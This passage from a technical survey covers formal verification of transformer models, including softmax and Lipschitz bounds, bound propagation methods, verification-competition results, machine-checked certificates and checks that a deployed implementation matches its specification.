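- If no score moves by more than ε, each sum changes by a factor between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so the logarithm of the odds changes by at most 2ε.
- The weight p(S) changes most when the log-odds go from −ε to ε, and it then changes by tanh(ε/2). Total variation is the largest such change over all sets S.

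Two keys whose score difference goes from −ε to ε reach this bound exactly.

| Largest score change ε | (e^(2ε) − 1)/2 | ε/2 | tanh(ε/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.859 | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 3.195 | 0.500 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 26.799 | 1.000 | 0.762 |

Total variation never exceeds 1, so the exponential bound is vacuous once ε exceeds about 0.55. The later paper also uses a hyperbolic-tangent bound. Its list of supporting Lean lemmas includes the name `softmax_tv_bridge_tanh` but not the lemma's statement.

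The checked exponential theorem implies a better bound than its own formula gives. If we split the path between two score vectors into n equal steps, apply the theorem to each, and add the results, we get n(e^(2ε/n) − 1)/2, which approaches ε as n grows. Total variation is therefore at most ε for every ε, which is a Lipschitz bound with twice the best constant.

The version with a separate cₜ for each key can be much tighter than a bound that depends only on the largest error, which the table doesn't show. Suppose one key has 1% of the attention and a possible score error of 1, while every other key has a possible error of 0.01. Then A is about 1.027 and the bound is 0.028. A bound that depends only on the largest error has to use ε = 1, and even the sharp one gives 0.462. Wei and colleagues tested an earlier certificate based on the largest error and found that it permitted no compression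 at any practical threshold.

The first formula was wrong. It gave a small bound whenever the cₜ were nearly equal, because equal errors cancel in softmax. But cₜ limits only the size of an error, so errors with equal cₜ can have opposite signs and not cancel. With two keys of equal weight and errors of +0.1 and −0.1, the true total variation is 0.0498, but the formula gave a bound of 0.0064. The corrected theorem gives 0.111. The first formula had passed 32,256 checks because each check compared averages over a batch of queries, which hid the violations for individual queries.

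There may also be a Lean proof of the constant 1/2 in the form that Nair gives. In *Riemannian Geometric Algebra Transformers*, Joseph (2026) gives a correct proof on paper, using the row-sum argument, that no attention weight changes by more than half the largest score change. According to a note that cites an archived software release, Lean verifies this lemma and thirteen other results. But the supplement includes no Lean statements or axiom lists, so it does not establish that Lean accepted this inequality. Settling the question would require building the release, running `#print axioms` on the softmax lemma, and comparing its statement with the printed one.

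### Multiplying constants through layers

If f has Lipschitz constant K and g has constant L, then applying f and then g has constant at most KL:

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · K · ‖x − y‖

The argument works only if the norm on g's input is the same as the norm on f's output. Mathlib contains this product rule as `LipschitzWith.comp`.

A residual connection adds 1 to the bound on a block's Lipschitz constant. If f has constant K, then x + f(x) has constant at most 1 + K, because the difference between two outputs is (x − y) + (f(x) − f(y)). The bound is therefore above 1 even when K is small. With K = 0.5, the bound is 1.5 for each layer and 1.5²⁴, or about 16,800, for 24 layers.

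The true Lipschitz constant of a stack can be far smaller than the product of its layers' constants. Emadi gives a chain of one-dimensional residual layers that alternately enlarge and shrink their input, so the total effect decays with depth. A two-dimensional example shows how the product rule misses such cancellation. Let odd layers multiply the first coordinate by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, and let even layers do the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.5, so the product rule gives about 16,800 for 24 layers. But each pair of layers multiplies both coordinates by 0.75, so the whole stack multiplies them by 0.75¹², or about 0.032. The product rule overestimates because it multiplies the layers' largest stretches even though they occur in different directions.

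Scaling down the residual branches limits the growth. If each of the 24 blocks computes x + f(x)/24 instead of x + f(x), the bound falls from 16,800 to 1.64. Dividing by the number of layers keeps the bound below e^0.5, about 1.65, at any depth. *ROAD* (2026) uses residual scaling in a small transformer at the end of a larger network and proves that its initial bound does not depend on depth. Training can then enlarge the weights, which increases the bound.

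Errors introduced inside a stack follow a similar rule. If block i makes an error of at most εᵢ, later blocks can multiply it by their Lipschitz constants, and the final error is at most the sum of the resulting errors. *BlockCert* (2025), which replaces transformer blocks with extracted copies, includes a Lean proof of a theorem of this kind. When every constant is at most 1, the bound is ε₁ + ε₂ + … . But the project could not prove that real transformer blocks have constants of at most 1 over all inputs. It assumes the Lipschitz property and gets its numbers partly from measurements, so Lean has checked the composition rule but not every number used in it.

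The printed stack theorem in Joseph's supplement leaves out part of this sum. It compares two networks whose attention differs in every layer, but it multiplies only the first layer's error by the layer constants. If 24 layers each have constant 1 and introduce an error δ, the total can reach 24δ, while the printed formula gives δ. A later corollary in the supplement includes a factor for the number of layers. The note about Lean covers both results, so either the Lean version of the theorem has a further assumption or it differs from the printed one.

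### Layer normalization at low variance

Layer normalization divides by a token's standard deviation, so it magnifies small differences in tokens whose coordinates are nearly equal. Emadi shows that its derivative at a token x has norm at most max|γ|/σ(x), where γ is the trained scale, σ(x) = √(Var(x) + ε), and ε is a small constant. This bound approaches its largest value, max|γ|/√ε, only as the variance approaches zero.

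For a token with coordinates a and −a, with γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, normalization turns the first coordinate into a/√(a² + 10⁻⁵). Increasing a from 0 to 0.003 raises the output from 0 to about 0.69, which is about 230 times the change in a, while increasing a from 1 to 1.003 raises the output by only about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

For a whole pre-norm layer, Emadi combines the product and residual rules:

(1 + N · M)(1 + N · F)

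N, M and F are the Lipschitz constants of normalization, attention and the feed-forward network. For a layer of BERT's shape in which every weight matrix has norm 1, M is at most 2,316. With N = 316 and F = 1, the bound is about 2.3 × 10⁸ per layer, or about 10¹⁰⁰ for twelve layers. If every token at a given input has a standard deviation of at least 1, a bound on the derivative at that input can use N = 1, but it is still 4,634 per layer and about 10⁴⁴ for twelve layers.

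*LAWS* (2026) gives a similar formula for pre-norm transformers that a program can evaluate quickly from the trained weights. It bounds the sensitivity of normalization by 1/σ_min, where σ_min is a lower limit on the tokens' standard deviation, so the result holds only if every input it covers meets that limit. Its proof applies each layer's constant to the token that moves furthest, which is valid only if the constant also measures change by the largest movement of any token. A constant based on the Euclidean length of the change across all n tokens could be too small by a factor of up to √n.

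### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

A classifier or language model computes one output logit for each possible answer and ranks the answers by these numbers. The margin is the gap between the highest output logit and the next one. If the whole network has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean length, the top answer cannot change while the input moves by less than

margin/(√2 · L)

To see why, note that if the input moves by r, the vector of output logits moves by at most Lr. The gap between two logits is the dot product of that vector with a vector of length √2, which has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. The gap therefore changes by at most √2 · Lr, which is less than the margin if r is below the radius.

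In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) state the result for all r-norms. Measuring changes by the largest coordinate, for example, replaces √2 with 2. They also point out that such a certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A model that is confidently wrong at one input stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

For the 24-layer example, L is about 16,800. Assume that this includes the final step that produces the output logits. A margin of 5 then certifies a radius of

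5/(1.414 × 16,800) ≈ 0.0002

A language model's input consists of separate tokens, so a certificate covers replacing one word only if the radius exceeds the distance between the two embedding vectors. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart. Certifying a radius of 1.41 with a margin of 5 requires L to be at most 2.5, which allows a constant of about 1.04 per layer over 24 layers.

### Keeping the units straight

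The product rule requires matching norms, and longer chains of bounds can mix quantities that don't belong together. Wei and colleagues found such a mistake in their own work on compressed attention memory. They describe each stage of a system with a contract:

output error ≤ a · input error + b

Chaining two contracts gives a combined multiplier of a₂a₁ and an added error of a₂b₁ + b₂. When b₁ and b₂ are both zero, this reduces to the product rule.

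Their first chain added two errors that measure different things, so the sum had no meaning. The storage error was a ratio, relative to the size of the stored entry. The other error, from the stage that selects which cached entries a query may use, was a total variation, which is an amount of attention. Automatic checks of the numbers missed the problem because each number was correct on its own.

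The fix was to make the error measure part of each contract's type, so two contracts fit together only if the output measure of the first matches the input measure of the second. The running software now rejects the faulty chain, and Lean rejects it as ill-typed. The Lean theorem `comp_sound` establishes the formula for chains that fit.

Chaining the bounds required theorems that convert one measure of change into another. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an error Δk in a key changes a score by at most ‖q‖ · ‖Δk‖/√d. The softmax theorem then converts this bound on score changes into a bound on total variation.

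After the repair, a review found that someone had wrongly labelled the selection error by hand as a total variation of attention weights, a mistake the type system could not catch. The error came from the separate scores that the selector uses. With the correct type, Lean would no longer combine the two errors, and no theorem relates the selector's scores to the resulting attention. The researchers measured the relation instead and labelled every result that depends on it as empirical.

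For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model with 43 layers, the storage part of the chain gave a total variation bound of 0.786 per layer, and 29 layers had a bound below 1. This bound counts only errors in the cache of recent tokens and treats the older, compressed entries as exact. With errors in those entries and the selection error included, the median bound was 1.473 on the 21 layers that use a selector, which is vacuous because total variation cannot exceed 1.

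The 43 per-layer bounds add up to 36.3, so their mean is 0.844, and 0.786 is presumably a median. Wei and colleagues call the total vacuous and do not present it as a bound on the model's output. Each layer has its own attention distributions, and the sum leaves out how later layers transform an earlier error. A bound on the output would have to include those layers' Lipschitz constants, which would make it even larger.

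Much of the looseness in each layer's bound comes from the choice of softmax inequality. For a score change ε of about 0.47, the exponential formula gives 0.786, while tanh(ε/2) is only about 0.23. In a later experiment with a different rounding method, the number of layers with an informative bound rose from 0 to all 43 after a switch to a hyperbolic-tangent bound. A better inequality can therefore make the single-layer bounds informative, but it does not fix the growth with depth.

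Measurements suggest that real errors grow more slowly than the worst case allows. In their certificate paper, Wei and colleagues aggressively compressed one layer at a time in a 28-layer model and found no loss of quality for any layer. They attribute the failures they did observe to errors that accumulate across layers. They also suggest that some aggressive methods still work because errors partly cancel, which the product rule cannot account for.

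### Training a transformer to have a small bound

One can keep the bound small during training instead of computing it for a finished model. LipsFormer, the design with scaled cosine attention, does not do this because it does not limit the weight matrices once training has begun, according to Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They add that its official code sets ε to 0 when it normalizes queries and keys, which may make any finite bound impossible.

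Newhouse and colleagues limit the norms of the weight matrices throughout training. One of their methods, spectral soft cap, reduces a matrix's largest singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors in its principal directions. They pair this method with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum norm, so the cap can always undo the growth from a single step. They also modify attention and the residual connections and remove layer normalization. They bound the whole network's sensitivity by adding or multiplying the bounds of its parts.

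| Training text | Parameters | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 2 million | below 2 | 60% |
| Internet text | 145 million | below 10 | 21.2% |
| Internet text | 145 million | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4% |
| Internet text | 145 million | none (ordinary model) | 39.4% |

Accuracy is how often the model predicts the next token correctly. The two texts differ in difficulty, so the 60% is not comparable with the other figures. On internet text, keeping the bound below 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. The model that matched the ordinary one has a finite bound, but with a margin of 5, that bound would certify a radius of around 10⁻²⁶⁴.

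That model behaves much better than its bound suggests. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The weight-limited model also trained stably without layer normalization. Limiting the weights therefore helped in practice, even though the resulting certificate is useless.

Smaller bounds did improve robustness in simpler networks without attention. Newhouse and colleagues trained two such image classifiers to the same accuracy, about 45%, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy as deliberately chosen changes to the images grew larger.

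Certified training has progressed further for images than for text. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales a convolution-free, Lipschitz-bounded design to a billion parameters. It improves on earlier methods in ordinary and certified accuracy on four image datasets, including ImageNet.

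## What can be proved about a particular trained transformer, and how large can it be?

Programs can prove that a small trained transformer keeps the same answer over a narrow range of inputs. Recent proofs for text cover models with up to three layers and about 1.6 million parameters outside the embeddings, and allow one token's vector to vary. For images in which every pixel may vary, the best verifier in a 2025 competition settled 125 of 200 test cases, on models with fewer than 80,000 parameters. These results require trusting the solver's answer. Lean has checked certificates only for networks without attention.

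Bound propagation uses the trained weights and a stated set of inputs to compute a range for every value in the network, while multiplying Lipschitz constants keeps only one number per layer.

### Intervals and lines

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden ReLU units:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

The output is |x|, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every value. Here a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but twice as wide as necessary, because a and b cannot both be 1. The method misses this because intervals do not record that both units depend on the same x.

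Linear bound propagation keeps this connection by bounding each value with a linear function of the input. Between −1 and 1, the graph of max(0, x) lies on or below the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its two ends. Therefore

y = a + b ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels and the bound is exact. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, starts at the output of a deep network and substitutes the bounds of one layer at a time until only the input remains. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line for terms with positive coefficients and the lower line for terms with negative coefficients.

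The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1, since max(0, x) ≥ αx for all of them. The best slope depends on the property being proved. For a lower bound on a, α = 0 gives 0 and α = 1 gives only −1, while for a lower bound on a − x, α = 1 gives 0 and α = 0 gives only −1. A version called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to suit the property. Every slope in the range gives a true bound, so bad tuning can make a proof attempt fail but cannot lead to a proof of a false statement.

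If the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the set of inputs into parts and bounds each part separately. In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough because both units are exactly linear on each side. In larger networks, the number of parts can double with every split.

### Why attention is harder than a ReLU layer

A ReLU unit has one input, and if the range of that input excludes zero, the unit is linear over that range and its linear bound is exact. Attention multiplies uncertain quantities together, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values, and a linear bound on a product is exact only if at least one factor is known. A layer with 30 tokens and four 64-dimensional heads has 230,400 such products in its scores and as many again in its outputs.

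Softmax adds a different difficulty because every weight depends on every score. Suppose each score in the running example, 0, 0.2 and 0.5, can move by up to 0.1. The third weight then lies between 0.378 and 0.475. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives a wider range, 0.349 to 0.520, because it allows the third score to be high in one and low in the other. The rearranged formula 1/(1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)) gives the exact range.

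Multiplying the values by the weights loses more precision. The first coordinates of the three values are 1, 3 and 2, so the output's first coordinate is p₁ + 3p₂ + 2p₃, which equals 2 + p₂ − p₁ because the weights sum to one.

| Method | Range for the output's first coordinate |
|---|---|
| Exact | 2.000 to 2.119 |
| Separate weight ranges, applied to 2 + p₂ − p₁ | 1.976 to 2.138 |
| Separate weight ranges, applied to p₁ + 3p₂ + 2p₃ | 1.800 to 2.330 |

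The last range is more than four times as wide as the exact one, because it allows all three weights to be high at once. Applying the normalization theorem removes most of the excess. This example treats the values as known, but in a real layer they vary too. The next layer then starts from ranges that are already too wide.

### Adjustable bounds for products

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, extend the idea of a tunable slope from ReLU to the products in attention. For x and y between −1 and 1, their bound takes the form

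xy ≥ α(x + y) − 1, for any α between −1 and 1

At α = 1 the difference between the two sides is (1 − x)(1 − y), and at α = −1 it is (1 + x)(1 + y). Neither is ever negative, and other values of α give a mixture of the two.

The earlier method, which Shi and colleagues published in 2020, always uses α = −1. On average over the square, every α leaves the same gap, so by that measure there is nothing to improve. But a robustness proof succeeds or fails at the worst input, and there the choice matters. Consider two expressions that are never less than 0.5:

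- xy + x + y + 1.5, which equals (1 + x)(1 + y) + 0.5. With α = −1 the lower bound is exactly 0.5. With α = 1 it is −3.5.
- xy − x − y + 1.5, which equals (1 − x)(1 − y) + 0.5. Here α = 1 gives 0.5 and α = −1 gives −3.5.

A method that fixes α = −1 can prove that the first expression is positive but not the second.

For a text classifier with two possible labels, the quantity to bound is the margin between the correct output logit and the other one. The verifier works as follows:

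1. Give every product in every attention layer its own adjustable parameters.
2. Propagate the bounds backwards from the margin to the perturbed embedding, which gives a lower bound of the form w · x + b.
3. Compute the smallest value of this expression over all embeddings within distance r of the original. In Euclidean length it is w · x₀ + b − r‖w‖, where x₀ is the original embedding.
4. Adjust the parameters by gradient steps to raise that smallest value.
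5. If it exceeds zero, no embedding within distance r can change the label.

Huang and colleagues trained BERT-like models with one to three layers to classify reviews from Yelp and sentences from SST, a standard sentiment dataset, as positive or negative. Each model has four heads, a width of 256 and feed-forward layers of width 512. With the usual projection matrices, three layers have about 1.6 million parameters. The researchers took 20 correctly classified examples from each dataset and perturbed one token's embedding at a time, for 60 token positions on Yelp and 50 on SST. They used a binary search of about 15 queries to find the largest perturbation radius that each method could certify.

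| Dataset | Layers | Accuracy | Average radius, fixed bounds | Average radius, adjustable bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 91.84% | 0.3065 | 0.3232 |
| Yelp | 2 | 91.89% | 0.2109 | 0.2213 |
| Yelp | 3 | 92.02% | 0.1300 | 0.1415 |
| SST | 1 | 83.94% | 0.4657 | 0.4680 |
| SST | 2 | 84.06% | 0.3291 | 0.3362 |
| SST | 3 | 84.61% | 0.2706 | 0.2786 |

These radii are measured in the Euclidean norm. Across all three norms in the experiment, the improvement ranged from 0.3% to about 10%. The new method certified a larger radius than the old one in about 85% of cases. The paper's introduction describes this differently, saying that the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot, which the experiments don't show.

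On Yelp, the certified radius falls by more than half from one layer to three, although accuracy hardly changes. The deeper models may be more sensitive, or the bounds may become looser with depth, and the certified radius alone is not enough to tell which. Looser bounds are at least part of the explanation, since in a separate test on three-layer networks the advantage of the tuned bounds over the fixed ones grew with depth.

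Huang and colleagues also tried a second family of bounds, the planes s(x + y) − 1 − s²/2, which touch the curved surface (x + y)²/2 − 1 from below. Each of these planes lies on or below some plane of the first family, α(x + y) − 1, so the second family can never give a tighter bound for a single product. Rescaling extends this result to any ranges of x and y. In the experiments, the second family had a lower average radius than the first in all 18 settings, and in five of them it was also worse than the fixed bounds.

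With tuned bounds, one query on a three-layer network took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the fixed bounds, so a full search for one token position can take 25 minutes. Huang and colleagues did not test perturbations of more than three positions, because they expected the radius to shrink so much that the methods would be hard to compare.

### Transformers in the verification competition

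VNN-COMP is an annual competition whose organizers run every submitted verifier on the same networks and properties, with a time limit for each case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a benchmark of two vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. Both classify 32 × 32 colour images into ten classes and have three attention heads. One has two layers and cuts the image into 4 patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of images correctly.

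The benchmark's models are shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. They also use batch normalization in place of layer normalization. After training, batch normalization uses fixed statistics, so it is a linear map and bound propagation loses no precision there. Layer normalization divides by a quantity that depends on the input, so a verifier would have to bound another ratio of uncertain numbers.

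The property requires the predicted class to stay the same when each of the 3,072 pixel values changes by at most 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Up to 3³⁰⁷² (about 10¹⁴⁶⁵) different stored images fall within this range, and the proof also covers all pixel values between those steps.

| Verifier | Cases verified, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 125 |
| PyRAT | 83 |
| NeuralSAT | 67 |

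The winning figure of 62.5% is the share of the 200 selected cases, not of all test images, for which the models were proved stable. The designers had first removed images that a basic linear method could already verify and images for which an attack found a change of class, which left cases that are hard to decide either way. None of the three tools found a counterexample among the 200, so the other 75 are undecided.

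The number of uncertain inputs can matter more than the number of parameters. Another benchmark contains image generators, some convolutional and some based on vision transformers, with 500,000 to 68 million parameters. Each generator produces a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to prove is that the estimate is close to the requested distance when five input numbers vary. Three tools solved all 21 cases, proving the property in 9 and finding a counterexample in 12. With only five uncertain inputs, a verifier can keep splitting the input region until the bounds are tight, which is impractical with 3,072 inputs.

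In the 2026 competition, this benchmark used the same two vision transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the same number of cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eight tools entered the benchmark, up from three, and that α,β-CROWN again won the competition overall. Second place went to vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

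### A solver's answer is not a certificate

Anyone can check a verifier's claim that a property is false by running the network once on the counterexample the verifier has to supply. The competition has no comparable check for the answer "verified", which stands unless a tool finds a counterexample.

The vision transformer benchmark is especially exposed to this problem because its designers removed the cases with known counterexamples. They warn that it may fail to reveal unsound verifiers. A program that always answered "verified" would have scored 200 out of 200 in 2025, because nobody produced a counterexample.

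Such errors occurred on other benchmarks. In one, the designers hid a counterexample in each of 50 cases. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT reported 12 cases as verified and CORA reported 18. Under one of the competition's two scoring rules, both tools received points for these answers. On a set of 200 image-classification cases, NNV reported 190 as verified, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. These add up to 219, so at least 19 of NNV's answers must be wrong. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues name proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal for the competition.

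A certificate lets a separate program check the argument without repeating the search. For the |x| example, it would list the range of x and the two upper lines. The checker confirms that each line is at least as high as the ReLU function at both ends of the range, then adds the lines. Checking only the ends is enough because ReLU is convex. For the bounds of Huang and colleagues, the certificate could be the final parameter values, which take many gradient steps to find but only one backward pass to check.

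TorchLean applies this division of labour, and its results show how much weaker a verifier can become when the work moves into Lean. George and colleagues ran several methods on 30 cases from MNIST-FC, a competition benchmark of fully connected networks that recognize handwritten digits.

| Method | Where it runs | Cases certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
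| Linear bounds | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Linear bounds with tuned slopes | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | external program, on a GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The external program's results become TorchLean claims only after the Lean checker has replayed them, so at least seven of the 13 still rest on the solver alone. Even the six are weaker than theorems, because the Lean program computes its bounds in ordinary floating-point numbers, which the proof kernel cannot reason about.

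MNIST-FC networks, which are not transformers, have two to six layers of 256 units, or a few hundred thousand parameters. The digits classifier for which TorchLean certified 318 of 360 images is not a transformer either, and it is far smaller, with 640 weights and 10 biases. It is also linear, so bound propagation needs no approximation, and the checker takes an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image.

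### A certifier with its own proof

A checker is also a program and can have bugs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents one written in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler requires a proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier computes a global Lipschitz bound from the weight matrices and compares it with the margin at a given input.

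They found that earlier, unverified certifiers could wrongly accept inputs. One cause is power iteration, a standard way to estimate how far a matrix can stretch a vector. It repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and measures the stretch. This measurement can never exceed the true maximum, so the estimate approaches the maximum from below, but a certificate needs an upper bound. For example, the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second has a maximum stretch of 2, but the trial vector (0.1, 0.995) gives a first estimate of only 1.015. A certifier that stopped there would report a safe radius almost twice as large as the correct one.

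The Dafny proof covers feedforward ReLU networks. Its method does not directly apply to standard transformers, because dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. A verified certifier for transformers would have to use local bounds or one of the modified forms of attention.

### Proofs that use the model's mechanism

Bound propagation works the same way for every network and doesn't require an explanation of how the network works. *Compact Proofs*, a 2024 paper on transformers that find the largest of K numbers, turns an explanation of the trained model into a proof about its accuracy on all inputs. The models have one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward network.

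For four numbers from 0 to 63 there are 16,777,216 possible inputs, and the simplest proof runs the model on each of them. That proof gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding, and its length grows exponentially with K. A shorter proof can use the mechanism, which is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. In simplified form:

1. Suppose that, for every query, a number's score is higher by at least 3 than the score of the number just below it. The largest of four numbers then has an attention weight of at least 1/(1 + 3e⁻³), or about 0.870.
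2. Suppose that the value vector of the largest number gives the correct answer a lead of at least 5 over every other answer, and that no other value vector can reduce the lead by more than 20.
3. The correct answer then leads by at least 0.870 × 5 − 0.130 × 20, or about 1.75, so the model is right.

Both assumptions involve only one or two numbers at a time, so a few thousand comparisons can replace nearly 17 million runs. The first step depends on the order property of softmax. Real models do not satisfy such conditions for every input, so the number of inputs the proof covers gives a lower bound on accuracy.

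The researchers trained 151 models from different random seeds and applied 102 proof strategies to them. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful explanation of the model gave tighter bounds. Proof length can therefore be used to test an explanation, because a wrong account of the mechanism cannot support a short proof with a strong bound.

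The main obstacle was "structureless noise", the small remainders with no evident pattern that are left over after an explanation describes the large patterns in a weight matrix. Handling each remainder separately would make the proof too long, so a short proof must assume the worst case for all of them at once, and these worst cases compound when matrices are multiplied. The product rule for Lipschitz constants gives loose bounds in deep networks for much the same reason.

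The proofs are computer-assisted, but no proof kernel has checked them. A handwritten argument shows that a program always returns a valid lower bound. The program, implemented in ordinary numerical code, then runs on the trained weights.

A successor, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), applied the approach to networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group. These networks have one hidden layer and no attention. For the group of all rearrangements of five objects, the proof took about a third as long as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained models. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful bound.

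A solver can also test the claim that only a small part of a network, called a circuit, is responsible for its behavior. The solver checks whether any input in a given region makes the circuit and the full network differ by more than a stated amount. If none does, the circuit is a faithful summary of the network on that region. Until recently, the competition's standard format could describe only one network at a time. The version that Ladner and colleagues introduced in 2026 allows several networks in one property, so it can express such comparisons. For attention, the solver would still have to handle the products and the softmax described above, now in two networks at once.

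### A proof that a model ignores part of its input

A robustness proof shows that certain changes to the input do not affect the output, which is desirable only if those changes should not matter. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) look for fixed strings that "overwhelm" a model. A string s overwhelms a model if the model's output on s followed by another string t is the same for every t up to a given length. Their algorithm takes a trained model and a string and tries to prove that the string overwhelms the model. They tested it on a one-layer transformer with layer normalization, a feed-forward network and rotary position encoding, a common way to represent word order.

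The dilution bound shows how this can happen. Suppose a query at a fixed position attends to 1,000 fixed tokens and 5 free ones, and every score lies between −1 and 1. The free tokens receive the most weight when their scores are all 1 and the others are all −1. Their total weight is then

5e² / (5e² + 1000) ≈ 0.036

If no value vector is longer than 1, adding the free tokens changes the attention output by at most 2 × 0.036, or about 0.07. If the rest of the model cannot turn a change of that size into a different top answer, the prediction is the same whatever the five tokens are. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this covers about 3 × 10²³ possible endings.

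Such a proof would be alarming if the free tokens were a user's question or a safety instruction at the end of a long document. But it is also a correct guarantee of stability with respect to those tokens, so a verifier with no information about their purpose would report it as a success.

### How large the models are

| Work | Largest model | Property | What supports the result |
|---|---|---|---|
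| Huang and colleagues | transformer with 3 layers and about 1.6 million parameters, excluding embeddings | the label is stable when one token's embedding moves within a small radius | unverified solver |
| VNN-COMP, image classifiers | transformers with 2 and 3 layers and at most 76,000 parameters | the class is stable when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | unverified solvers |
| VNN-COMP, image generators | up to 68 million parameters, in a set that includes transformers | the estimated distance matches the requested one, with 5 uncertain inputs | unverified solvers |
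| *Compact Proofs* | transformer with 1 layer and 1 head | a lower bound on accuracy over all inputs | handwritten proof and unverified numerical code |
| Stambler and colleagues | transformer with 1 layer | the output ignores all text after a fixed string | computer-generated proof, with no proof kernel |
| George and colleagues, MNIST-FC | fully connected, layers of 256 units | the predicted digit is stable | Lean program using floating-point numbers |
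| George and colleagues, digits | linear, 650 parameters | the predicted digit is stable when every input moves by up to 0.02 | certificate checker written in Lean |
| Tobler and colleagues | feedforward ReLU networks | the class is stable within a given radius | certifier with a machine-checked proof in Dafny |

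## Is the program that runs the one the theorem describes?

The program that runs is not exactly the one the theorem describes. A theorem about attention describes a formula or a graph of operations, while a graphics processor runs machine code that several tools produce from a Python program. Researchers have proved some of these translations correct, including those for a few attention kernels, but each proof covers only some of the steps, so users must trust the rest.

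### Where the meaning can change

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN usually read a model from a file in ONNX, a standard exchange format. An export tool can create this file by running the Python program once on a sample input and recording only the operations performed in that run. For example, a program might apply a padding mask only when a batch contains padding. If the sample batch has none, the exported graph has no mask, and any proof about it concerns a model that includes padding in its attention averages.

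A compiler then rewrites the graph by merging operations, reordering sums and rearranging arrays in memory. One common rewrite replaces the separate steps of attention (scores, mask, softmax and average) with a single fused operation. The two versions must use the same mask convention. If "true" means "may attend" in one and "blocked" in the other, every token attends only to positions that should be blocked.

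The fused operation calls a GPU kernel, in which hundreds of threads share memory and have to wait for each other at the right moments. For NVIDIA processors, a compiler turns the kernel into PTX, the lowest-level language that NVIDIA documents, and NVIDIA's software then turns PTX into machine code.

Different teams also write separate programs for the same model. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains reference versions of many language models, and vLLM contains faster versions for serving users. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that compares the two. Emerge runs both computation graphs on the same input and looks for intermediate results that match to within a tolerance of 0.01. It then tries to find a general rule that explains each match.

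In GPT-2, for example, the two libraries store a weight matrix in transposed layouts and use different operations for the same linear map. Emerge infers the rule

linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c)

where both sides compute ac + b. It then reuses the rule in later layers. If the rules connect the graphs all the way to their outputs, Emerge declares the implementations equivalent.

A solver can prove some of these rules, but not the one for attention. vLLM computes attention in a single fused operation whose internals Emerge can't analyze, so Emerge tests the rule on random inputs. The verdict for the whole model therefore depends on testing attention, the step this field's theorems are about. The method works well for finding bugs. It detected 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new problems that developers later confirmed.

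### TorchLean's single graph

TorchLean avoids some of these translations by using one graph for everything. Each node of the graph records an operation, the earlier nodes it takes as input, and the shape of its output. There are no loops, so a program can evaluate the nodes in order. A layer that computes ReLU(Wx + b) becomes three nodes:

1. v₁ = Wx
2. v₂ = v₁ + b
3. v₃ = ReLU(v₂)

Each operation has a mathematical definition in Lean that works for several kinds of number. With real numbers, the graph defines the function that the theorems describe. With 32-bit numbers, it runs as a program, and with intervals, it produces bounds. The value, gradient and bound for v₂ all belong to the same node, so a bound can't silently refer to a different quantity from the one the program computes.

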